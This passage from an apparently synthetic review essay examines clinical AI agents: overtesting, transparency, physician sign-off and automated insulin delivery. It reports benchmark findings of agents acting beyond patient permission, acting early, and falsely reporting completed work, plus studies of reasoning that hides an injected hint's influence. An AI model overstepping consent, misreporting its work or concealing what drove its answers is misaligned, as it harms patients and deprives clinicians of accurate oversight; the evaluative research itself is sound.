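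These ratings are consistent with AMIE planning too many tests, but they do not establish it. A plan can score poorly on cost-effectiveness because it includes an unnecessary scan or because it uses an expensive test where a cheaper one would do. The comparison was also uneven, because AMIE had only its chat with the patient, while the clinicians had the transcript of that chat and could also examine the patient and read the record.

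Brodeur and colleagues think this lack of context led AMIE, correctly, to consider more possible diagnoses, which made its plans less economical. For example, if a patient reports a sore calf, a doctor who can see a fresh bruise may not need a scan for a blood clot. If this explanation is right, AMIE would plan fewer tests with access to the EHR and examination findings. If AMIE instead has a built-in preference for testing, its overtesting would be harder to fix. We cannot tell from the study which explanation is right.

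The safety result also calls for caution because 98 patients were too few to detect rare but serious harm. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints.

### Agents that exceed their permission

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests whether agents doing administrative work widen their task or act too soon, which *The Value Sensitivity Gap* and the AMIE study cannot show because both evaluate recommendations. It simulates 47 real cases from a patient advocacy service. In each one, an agent has to obtain something for a patient, such as a walker, by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Software checks at every step whether the agent has evidence for what it is doing and the patient's permission to do it.

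Agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs across 14 models. In 254 of those 921 runs (28%), they also broke at least one rule. They acted without a necessary permission in 164 runs, acted or sent messages without evidence in 126, and did something expressly prohibited in 88, and some runs fall into more than one of these categories. Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%.

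When a patient wanted a mobility scooter, Claude Opus 5 asked for permission to contact his primary care office, and he agreed. The agent then certified that he had reviewed how to withdraw his consent, though it had never asked him whether he had. Later it booked an assessment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing his consent to contact the primary care office. He would probably have agreed if the agent had asked, but it treated a narrow permission as covering a wider task.

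Other agents acted too early. Some sent appointment details before the clinic had confirmed them, and some submitted a release of medical records before finding out what the patient was willing to share. Unlike a wrong appointment time, the disclosure of a medical record to the wrong recipient can't be undone.

Saving effort does not explain these violations, since successful runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that did not. Not knowing the rules explains only some of the violations. Agents opened a guide to obtaining consent in 76% of runs, and permission failures still occurred in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the others.

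The agents could usually follow a safe plan but often failed to find one themselves. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a plan that the researchers had already checked, the share of runs that achieved the outcome without a violation rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other.

The benchmark covers paperwork, so its 28% is not an estimate of how often an agent would start a drug without permission. It also has no human comparison, and busy human advocates may cut corners too. All three researchers are affiliated with the company Baba. Still, the software checked what the agents did, so the benchmark gives more direct evidence of overstepping than a study of advice can.

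### Defibrillators that shocked dying patients

Automatic treatment can also become too aggressive when nobody revisits an old decision. An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) is a device under the skin that detects dangerous heart rhythms and stops them with an electric shock. It is much simpler than a clinical agent, but it also treats patients without anyone approving each shock. This design is right for someone who wants to survive a cardiac arrest, because there is no time to ask.

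An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) keeps working until someone reprograms it, even if the aim of care has changed because the patient is dying. Swedish researchers examined 125 ICDs removed after death and found that 31% of the patients had received shock treatment in their last 24 hours. About half of the patients had a do-not-resuscitate order, which is an instruction to staff and does not change the device's settings. Of the patients with an order, 65% still had the shock function switched on a day before they died.

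The rate of ICD shocks near the end of life is uncertain because hospitals do not routinely read the device's memory after a patient dies. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study in which 9% of patients had shocks in their last month. Only 35% had ever discussed switching the device off, although guidelines recommend raising the subject early and often.

Progress has been slow. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* covers 18 years of practice, during which clinicians switched off the shock function before death in 42% of patients. The proportion rose until 2014 and then levelled off. A third of the deactivations happened only on the patient's last day, so families often had to face the question in a crisis.

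A clinical agent could repeat this mistake if it kept renewing Mrs. Lind's monthly anticoagulant prescription after she had chosen comfort care. Unlike an ICD, it can read her record and ask her doctor to review the drug when her goals of care change. It should ask rather than stop the drug on its own, because a patient in comfort care may still want to avoid a disabling stroke, just as a patient who declines resuscitation may still want a working defibrillator.

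### When an agent does too little

Caution can also harm patients, as when an agent keeps Mrs. Lind's anticoagulant paused after the specialist has advised a restart. An agent that asks her doctor about every small detail may also harm her, because the doctor will start to ignore its messages.

Several studies suggest that serious errors come more often from doing too little than from doing too much. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Depending on the AI model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Omissions, such as leaving out an important test, made up more than 80% of these errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's.

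That does not mean over-treatment is rare. Wu and colleagues told raters to consider only medical harm to the patient, not cost, so a wasteful but fairly safe test would hardly show up. Their automatic grader also often marked an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned advice and follow-up, which a doctor might supply anyway.

*IatroBench* (2026) also found harm from omission in all six models it tested, and generally less harm from wrong action. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 1.13 for omission harm and 0.09 for action harm. Liu, Ding and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in up to 52% of emergency cases, including respiratory failure.

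These findings are compatible with those on excessive care, because the same model can make both errors. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, DeepSeek-R1-32B often recommended unnecessary visits and tests while missing necessary ones. An agent might order a needless scan for Mrs. Lind and fail to arrange the blood test she needs.

Agents also stop work too early. In BABA-Bench, 71% of the incomplete runs ended because the agent closed the case before finishing the required work. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed success, 32% came from runs that had not achieved the required outcomes. A false report of success may be worse for a doctor than a request for help, because it gives the doctor no reason to check the work.

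An agent that interprets its task too narrowly can also leave out useful information. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which evaluates agents that deal directly with patients, rates them higher when they go beyond the immediate request, for example by warning about a drug interaction, and treats purely transactional replies as a shortcoming. This need not conflict with limits on what an agent may do. If Mrs. Lind asks the agent to move an appointment and it notices that she has started taking ibuprofen, which can cause stomach bleeding, it should tell her and her doctor, which it can do without permission to change her drugs.

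A general instruction to do more or less is therefore a crude remedy. Wu and colleagues found that prompts encouraging complete answers improved general-purpose models but made specialised clinical tools worse. Telling an agent to be less aggressive could also have mixed effects, and might remove needed follow-up along with unnecessary scans.

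## Transparency: what clinicians and patients need to see

A doctor can stop an unwanted plan only if the screen shows what is wrong with it. For example, Mrs. Lind's agent mistakes a paused anticoagulant for a forgotten one. If it shows her doctor only a drafted order and a stroke score, the doctor won't see the mistake, because the order looks normal and the score is correct.

Transparency is the degree to which people can see a plan, the reasons for it, its uncertainty and the values built into it. Each of these reveals different conflicts.

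| What people can see | In Mrs. Lind's case | Conflict it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The planned steps, before they happen | Restart the drug tonight, book a blood test, write to her family doctor | The agent has gone beyond the task the doctor gave it |
| The facts and sources relied on | A medication list without an anticoagulant, a stroke score, a guideline | The agent has missed the reason for a doctor's decision |
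| The options rejected | Waiting for the specialist's reply | The agent has ruled out what the doctor intended or the patient would choose |
| The uncertainty | No recorded reason for the missing drug | The agent is about to commit while a question is still open |
| The values assumed | A stroke counts as three times as bad as a bleed | The agent weighs the outcomes differently from Mrs. Lind |
| The log afterwards | Which records the agent searched and which orders it placed | The agent exceeded its permission or reported work it had not done |
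| Disclosure to the patient | Mrs. Lind learns that an agent proposed the restart | She objects to the plan, or to the agent's part in it |

A log cannot stop the plan it records, but it can help protect later patients. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog, a standard format for recording each use of a medical AI system. Every entry has nine fields, including the model, the user, the inputs, the outputs and the outcome. Logs from four deployments in the US, Switzerland and Vietnam showed, among other things, that laboratory testing increased after alerts about deteriorating intensive care patients. The increase could reflect good care or excessive testing, and a hospital can use the log to find out which. A log for Mrs. Lind's agent would show that it had searched only for active drug orders, and the hospital could then change how the agent searches.

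None of this requires explaining the calculations that turn the model's input into its output. Mrs. Lind's doctor can see that the agent plans to restart a drug without knowing how the model represents drugs. For *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026) searched for healthcare agents with some built-in form of explanation and found nine suitable studies among 1,102 records. Most of the agents showed written reasoning and links to the evidence they had retrieved, but few offered any analysis of the model itself. None of the studies reported prospective use in a clinic, and few described how a person would oversee the agent.

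### A plan summary for Mrs. Lind

A useful summary of the agent's plan might read as follows.

> I plan to restart Mrs. Lind's anticoagulant tonight, check her blood count in a week and write to her family doctor. I have not placed any orders yet. The plan is based on her atrial fibrillation, a stroke score of at least 3 and her current medication list. I am assuming the anticoagulant was omitted by mistake. The record gives no reason for stopping it, but it stopped around the time of her stomach bleed, and a question to a specialist is still unanswered. I decided against waiting for the specialist, which would be the better plan if someone paused the drug on purpose. I counted a stroke as three times as bad as a major bleed, which is a default I used because the record does not show what she wants. If a stroke is less than twice as bad to her, she would do better without the drug. Did you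 stop the drug on purpose?

The doctor can answer the question immediately. A more conventional justification would be that Mrs. Lind has atrial fibrillation, her score favours treatment and she is not taking an anticoagulant. All of these statements are true, and a doctor who checked each one against the record could still sign the order.

An agent cannot list an assumption it has not detected. Developers can partly address this with fixed rules in separate software. For example, whenever a plan restarts a drug that the patient used to take, a rule can require the summary to give the recorded reason for stopping it or state that the agent found none. Such rules cover only the assumptions that someone anticipated. The summary also has to stay short, because a doctor with twenty drafts to sign will not read forty assumptions for each. Assumptions that would reverse the plan if they were wrong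 should come first.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that shows clinicians some of what they need to see. It records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option, so a clinician can see how close the second choice came to the first. Its evaluation used past cases, so it doesn't show whether doctors would read the record or change a decision because of it.

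A probability helps only if it is calibrated, meaning the system is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of a program that examines bone marrow and gives a cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell, a type that doctors count to diagnose a blood cancer. If the program reports only "plasma cell", the doctor doesn't learn that it was nearly a coin toss. Gitau would have the program leave such cells unclassified and pass them to an expert.

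An agent may need to show more than one probability for a plan. Suppose Mrs. Lind's agent is 95% sure that restarting the drug is right if it was left off by accident, but only 70% sure that it was an accident. If restarting is wrong whenever the pause was deliberate, the agent's confidence in the plan should be 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. Displaying only the 95% could mislead the doctor about the plan, even if that figure is perfectly calibrated for the medical question.

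### Labels for the values in a model

The weight of three in that summary is a value judgement, and most such judgements never appear on a screen. The Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE) project brings together clinicians, developers and ethicists. Its members proposed "Values In the Model" labels in a 2026 *NEJM AI* article. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes the article as led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard.

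*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each procedure recommends an MRI scan to rule out something rare and serious, while a system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation, and neither reveals whose interests influenced it.

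The label would show whether a system tends to recommend intervention or restraint, whether it puts a patient's autonomy ahead of preventing harm, and how much weight it gives to saving resources. Developers would supply some of this information, such as whether they had trained the system to recommend more procedures. The rest would come from testing the system on a library of cases in which values conflict. In one case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications of anorexia refuses supplements, and the choice is whether to feed her by tube against her will. Of the clinicians asked, 47% chose to respect her autonomy and 53% chose to prevent imminent harm. The 14 language models tested were also divided. Because there is no agreed answer, the label would show whose choices the system's resemble, for example that they usually match those of most insurers but not those of most patients.

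Such a label would help a hospital choose a product, but it would help Mrs. Lind's doctor less, because the doctor can't tell from an agent's general tendency to intervene what it assumed about her. Basu found that one model's default differed between a heart case and a cancer case, and argues that labels would have to be specific to a field of medicine. A hospital's own instructions can also change an agent's tendencies, so a label for the model alone could be wrong for the agent the hospital runs. The tests should measure how far recommendations change in response to patients' values, since the models in Basu's experiment acknowledged those values far more reliably than they acted on them.

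Basu reports that the RAISE group found no existing organisation with the combined expertise to run the scheme. The test cases would also need regular replacement, because published benchmarks tend to end up in developers' training data. Earlier labels faced the more basic problem of making information intelligible and checkable for the people who need it. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, which describes a "Model Facts" label for clinicians, cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that this is hard, while publishing information is easy.

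### Do doctors decide better when they see reasons?

Regulators and developers often assume that a doctor who sees the reasons for bad advice will reject it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to make diagnoses for patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw advice from an AI model, and half of them also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. Some of the models were deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

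Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Sound advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The roughly two-point benefit of heatmaps with biased advice could easily be chance, though the data are also consistent with a benefit of up to seven points. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

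A heatmap is a poor explanation because it shows which area of an image the software relied on, but not how it interpreted that area. Current agents give written answers with sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of such answers with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions, saw the answers and cited passages from an AI assistant called CORA, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

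Citations seemed to influence both whether physicians corrected wrong answers and whether they abandoned right ones. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 76.9% of cases if at least one citation seemed supportive, and in 34.0% if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if at least one citation seemed supportive, and in 23 of 25 (92%) if none did.

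The second comparison rests on 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good or bad citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their answer. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, or that only had a second look at the questions, so the 11.8 points cannot be attributed to the citations. Still, the likely mechanism is a familiar one, in which a busy reader takes a passage as proof because it covers the right disease and drug, even though it does not establish the answer.

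Written explanations have helped more in other settings. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from its errors 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those who also saw an explanation written by a language model. One plausible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the explanation. A dermatologist reading a cited passage has to draw on knowledge that isn't in it.

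The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. An explanation that is safe to show Mrs. Lind's doctor might therefore persuade Mrs. Lind too easily.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

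Language models often write out a series of steps before answering, known as a chain of thought. These steps are faithful if they describe what led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence that they are often unfaithful. In one experiment it cites, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written steps mentioned the suggestion about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Yet of the 35 medical AI papers from 2024 and 2025 that Barez and colleagues examined, 14 relied on the written steps as an account of how the model reasoned.

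In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, with a hint that named a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. Similarly, an agent could adopt a mistaken diagnosis from a referral letter and justify it with the patient's symptoms, without ever mentioning the letter.

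Other experiments remove the evidence that a model cites and see whether its answer changes. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Their score for an answer is

*number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ number of concepts cited*

In answering one question about a newborn, a model cited five concepts. Its answer changed when the researchers removed mention of the heart defect but not when they removed mention of the baby's unusual facial features. Three of the five removals changed the answer, for a score of 0.6. The average score across all models and questions was 0.233. In a similar test, Afolabi and colleagues found that only about 10% of stated steps made a difference.

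These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If a patient has crushing chest pain, a raised troponin and a typical heart tracing, a good doctor would still diagnose a heart attack without any one of these findings, even though all three are real reasons for the diagnosis. Easy questions also tend to contain several clues that point to the same answer, which could explain why correct answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.212 against 0.398). Bolla and colleagues found that difference troubling and suggest that models reach correct answers by shortcuts. The hint experiments are stronger evidence, because the hint demonstrably changed the answer and the explanation didn't mention it.

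*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined models' written reasoning as well as their answers. The researchers made small clinical changes to exam questions, such as replacing "acute" with "chronic". In 72.9% of cases, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not reflect the change. For example, when asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, one model still discussed the acute form. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The concern is that the reasoning described a different case from the one the model was given, much as Mrs. Lind's agent plans for the more common case of a patient whose drug dropped off the list.

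The 72.9% figure comes from 11 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Afolabi and colleagues tested leading products from 2025, but newer models have since replaced them. These results therefore don't show whether current agents are equally unfaithful or whether the problem has gone away.

### Why checkable facts still help

Mrs. Lind's doctor can use the plan summary without trusting the agent's account of its own reasoning. The doctor knows whether the drug was "omitted by mistake" and can correct that line regardless of how the model produced it. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping written reasoning for communication and monitoring, as long as no one treats it as a sufficient explanation without further checks.

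One such check tests whether the plan depends on the stated assumption. A developer could add "paused until the specialist replies" to a copy of Mrs. Lind's record and run the agent again. If it still plans a restart, the plan did not depend on the assumption, and correcting the assumption may not help. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* suggests tests of this kind, in which researchers remove results from a chart or specify in advance how a finding should change the decision. A hospital could run these tests before using an agent, so that doctors don't have to.

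Sources need similar care. A guideline may support the claim that patients with Mrs. Lind's score usually benefit from an anticoagulant, but no source supports the claim that someone forgot to prescribe hers. If the summary attaches each citation to the exact claim it supports and marks the assumption as unsupported, the doctor is less likely to let confidence in the first claim carry over to the second. Chanda and colleagues propose tests of designs that separate passages that prove an answer from passages merely on the same subject, and that require an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer.

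The weakness of this approach is that the agent can leave things out. An agent that a hospital has set up to shorten stays might favour a restart because it allows Mrs. Lind to go home today, but list only her stroke risk. Every fact in the summary would be accurate. To catch this, someone has to check the agent's instructions and its behaviour across many patients, and value labels and logs are more useful for that than a summary. The software, not the agent, should also record what the agent did, because agents in tests by Vasudevan and colleagues sometimes reported work they had not done.

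### Telling the patient that an AI took part

Doctors seldom tell patients that software read their heart tracing. In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Mello, Char and Xu (2025) ask whether doctors should treat AI the same way. Informed consent requires doctors to disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept care. But according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues caution that disclosing every tool could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

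Patients generally want openness but differ about the details. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* surveyed 313 patients in an American safety-net health system, which serves many people on low incomes. Of these patients, 92% stressed transparency and 82% stressed oversight by clinicians. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports more mixed views from interviews. One man compared the doctor to a plumber whose tools are not the customer's concern, while another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

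A participant in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* objected that surgeons don't ask permission for each type of suture. That comparison holds for an agent that tidies Mrs. Lind's medication list, but not for one that weighs her risk of stroke against her risk of bleeding, because she may weigh those risks differently and has a right to decide.

Telling Mrs. Lind only that "AI was used in your care" would give her little to act on. Her doctor could instead say that the hospital's software suggested restarting the drug on the assumption that she would much rather risk a bleed than a stroke, and that nobody had asked her. She could then correct the assumption. Timing also matters. Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to hear about AI before it played a part in their care. If the agent writes to Mrs.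 Lind directly, it should identify itself in the first message, since she might otherwise believe that her doctor had already approved its proposal.

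## Controllability: how people direct, stop and correct an agent

Suppose Mrs. Lind's doctor reads in the plan summary that the agent will restart her anticoagulant tonight, and sees that this is a mistake. The summary helps only if the doctor can still intervene. Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, limit, stop, correct and reverse what an agent does.

| When | What people can do | In Mrs. Lind's case |
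|---|---|---|
| Before a step | Set the goal and scope, withhold permissions, approve, edit or reject a draft | The doctor tells the agent to chase the specialist and leave her drugs alone |
| During the plan | Interrupt the agent or take over from it | The doctor halts the plan and phones the specialist |
| After a step | Cancel or reverse it, and correct whatever led to it | The doctor cancels the order and records why the drug is on hold |

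*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* calls for similar powers of review, intervention and override, and warns that "information is not agency". A doctor who can read the plan but not change it may know that it is wrong and be unable to stop it. Controls without information are no better, because a doctor who has not seen the mistake has no reason to stop the agent.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause harm. Suppose it is switching a patient from warfarin to apixaban, and a doctor presses stop after it has cancelled the first drug but before it has ordered the second, leaving the patient with no order for either. A good stop control would show which steps the agent has finished and what someone must do next to keep the patient safe.

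Some steps are easier to undo than others. Mrs. Lind's doctor can cancel a blood test without harming her, but cannot take back a tablet she has swallowed, so approval in advance matters much more for the tablet.

### Permissions and sign-off

The simplest way for a hospital to limit an agent is to withhold tools from it. If Mrs. Lind's agent could read her record and message staff but not order drugs, it could not restart her anticoagulant, even if nobody had foreseen that mistake. A written instruction is weaker because the agent may misread it. But if the agent lacks the tool and the specialist does advise a restart, the doctor has to enter the order by hand.

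Sign-off saves some of that work, because the agent prepares the order and a clinician approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of K Health, an online clinic whose chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments. Clinicians then review the transcript and talk to the patient, and a physician must explicitly review every prescription before it goes out.

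The design of the approval screen affects how much control the doctor has. If Mrs. Lind's doctor can only accept or reject the whole plan, the doctor may approve the restart just to get the blood test. Letting the doctor approve each step separately would avoid that.

A rejection also has to affect what the agent proposes later. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people be able to question and override an agent's guidance, and that the agent take this into account in its later guidance. Otherwise the agent might draft the same order for Mrs. Lind every morning until somebody signs it. But an agent can also generalize too much from one rejection. Her doctor rejected the order because of a recent bleed and a pending reply, so the agent should not drop anticoagulants from her plans for good, or from other patients' plans. It could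 avoid both errors more easily if the doctor briefly explained why when deleting the order.

### When silence counts as consent

When an action requires sign-off, the agent must wait for a clinician's answer before taking it. To limit the resulting delays, Singh and colleagues' design for a chronic disease agent sends each proposed action along one of three routes.

| Route | Typical actions | If the clinician does not respond |
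|---|---|---|
| Act | Low-risk administrative steps, such as a refill reminder, when the agent is confident and the patient is not unusual | The agent has already acted |
| Act unless the clinician objects in time | Clinical steps of moderate risk or confidence, such as a standard increase in medication | The agent goes ahead |
| Wait for a decision | New drugs, high-risk steps, unusual patients, conflicts with the patient's stated wishes | Nothing happens |

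The middle route addresses a common problem that researchers call therapeutic inertia, in which doctors leave a patient's blood pressure too high for months without changing the treatment. But a doctor who does not answer may have agreed, gone off shift or never seen the message.

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 dose changes, of which 50 are wrong. Doctors open 80% of the proposals before the deadline and stop 30 of the 40 wrong ones they open. If unanswered proposals go ahead, 20 wrong changes reach patients, including 10 that nobody opened. If unanswered proposals wait, only 10 wrong changes get through, but 190 correct ones are delayed. Letting unanswered proposals go ahead therefore avoids 19 delays for each extra mistake. That trade-off could be acceptable for a small increase in a blood pressure drug but unacceptable for an anticoagulant after a bleed.

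Money could also influence the choice of default. Singh and colleagues match their agent's rewards to a Medicare scheme that pays providers if at least half of their patients meet a treatment target or improve by a minimum amount. A clinic in such a scheme has a financial reason to let proposed treatment increases go ahead when doctors don't respond, even though some doctors may have deliberately accepted a higher blood pressure.

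The routing rules would not reliably protect Mrs. Lind. They send any conflict with a patient's documented preferences to a clinician, but nobody has documented hers. Because she has taken the drug before and guidelines favour it for her condition, restarting it could look routine enough for the middle route. If the proposal arrived on a Friday evening and her doctor did not respond, she might be back on the drug by Saturday. The doctor's silence would also not count as her consent.

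Singh and colleagues would let the agent do more without review as it proves reliable. This makes sense if people have checked its decisions. But if the software counted unanswered proposals as accepted, an agent could gain more freedom because doctors were too busy to read its messages. The paper's simulations test how the agent learns but don't test whether the routing keeps patients safe.

The middle route is easiest to defend when a step is simple to reverse, delay would do harm, and the software can confirm that the clinician opened the message. If nobody has opened it, the software should send it to a colleague before the deadline.

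### The guardrailed AMIE trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested sign-off with guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician. It takes a history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks questions to tell them apart, and then summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. A second model checks every message for a diagnosis or recommendation before the patient sees it, and can revise the message up to three times. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because they thought a model trained to be helpful might answer a worried patient who asked for a diagnosis or advice, even if it had been instructed not to.

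After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps. A supervising physician reads both alongside the interview transcript, on a screen that the researchers designed with ten physicians. The physician can edit both, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The review can take place hours after the interview, so no physician has to watch the chat live.

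The trial used 60 scenarios, with actors playing the patients by text chat. Each actor played the same scenario once each with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. More experienced physicians then reviewed the drafts without knowing who or what had written them, and a separate group of physicians rated the work before and after the review.

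| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Scenarios in which edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation, though the consultation times came from an earlier study. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to clinicians, because physicians do not normally withhold their advice and had no training for this task. Vedadi and colleagues say the trial probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

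None of g-AMIE's lapses was definitely medical advice, but people don't always agree on what counts as advice. Three raters who labelled earlier AMIE conversations agreed only 80% of the time. A ban on advice is therefore harder to enforce than a ban on placing orders, which a hospital can impose by removing the agent's ordering tool.

### What the physicians' review added

Across all three groups, the reviewing physicians judged that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. But their edits to g-AMIE's work lowered diagnostic quality in 13 of the 60 scenarios (21.7%), raised it in 4 (6.7%) and left it about the same in 43.

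One likely explanation is that g-AMIE's diagnoses were often better than the reviewer's own would have been, so changing them risked making them worse. Trials of physicians working with AI raise the same concern. The physicians' edits improved the human interviewers' diagnoses more often than g-AMIE's, which fits this explanation.

Some of the decline may reflect how the raters judged the notes. The physicians often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. A rater could mark the shorter note down even if the patient would get the same care. The physicians also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and often added tests or more urgent care. In a trial of 60 scenarios, average quality could fall slightly even if the review prevented a disastrous error in one of them.

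The high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the drafts were sound. The physicians accepted just as many messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose leading diagnosis was right less often. Independent raters approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, and their usual complaint was poor editing. The screen may also have raised the acceptance rate. In interviews, physicians said it gave them too few ways to contact the patient or escalate care. A physician with one question for the patient had to choose between sending the message and requesting a new consultation.

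The trial provides little evidence about whether review protects a clinician's intent, because the reviewers had never met the patients and had made no earlier decisions about their care. Mrs. Lind's doctor, by contrast, knows why the drug is on hold. Review may therefore catch conflicts with intent better than it improves diagnoses, if the reviewer knows the patient. A hospital that sent drafts to whichever doctor was free would lose much of that benefit.

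### Automated insulin delivery: control without step-by-step approval

Some treatments involve more decisions than anyone could approve. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all day, and too much can make their blood glucose dangerously low. Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, many systems do this every five minutes, which comes to 288 times a day.

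Users of Omnipod 5, an automated insulin delivery system, can choose a glucose target from 110 to 150 mg/dL and set different targets for up to eight periods of the day, according to *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*. They can also turn the automated mode off. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* reports that the system suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose, and that an "Activity" setting raises the target to 150 mg/dL and reduces automatic delivery. People can use this setting for exercise, which tends to lower glucose.

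Patients can also use the target to express a preference. Someone who lives alone and fears low glucose during the night can set a higher target for those hours and accept somewhat higher glucose. The software then makes dozens of decisions overnight in line with that choice, without anyone having to approve them.

Users still have to tell the system about meals, because the algorithm cannot otherwise detect that someone is about to eat. Nearly all systems require users to enter the carbohydrates in a meal. The exception, the iLet Bionic Pancreas, needs only a rough description of the meal.

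Developers automated insulin pumps gradually. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes how earlier pumps could suspend insulin before a predicted glucose low, and later systems could also give extra insulin when glucose was too high. A hospital could similarly let an agent hold drugs at first and start them only later. But holding a drug is not always safer, because a patient like Mrs. Lind may have a stroke without it.

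Some people with diabetes build their own versions of these systems from open-source software, partly because they want more flexible targets, although no regulator has approved the homemade versions. Control through settings and alarms depends on the user's ability to respond. The FDA clearance record for one dosing algorithm, reproduced by Innolitics, excludes people who cannot notice alarms or monitor their glucose as recommended.

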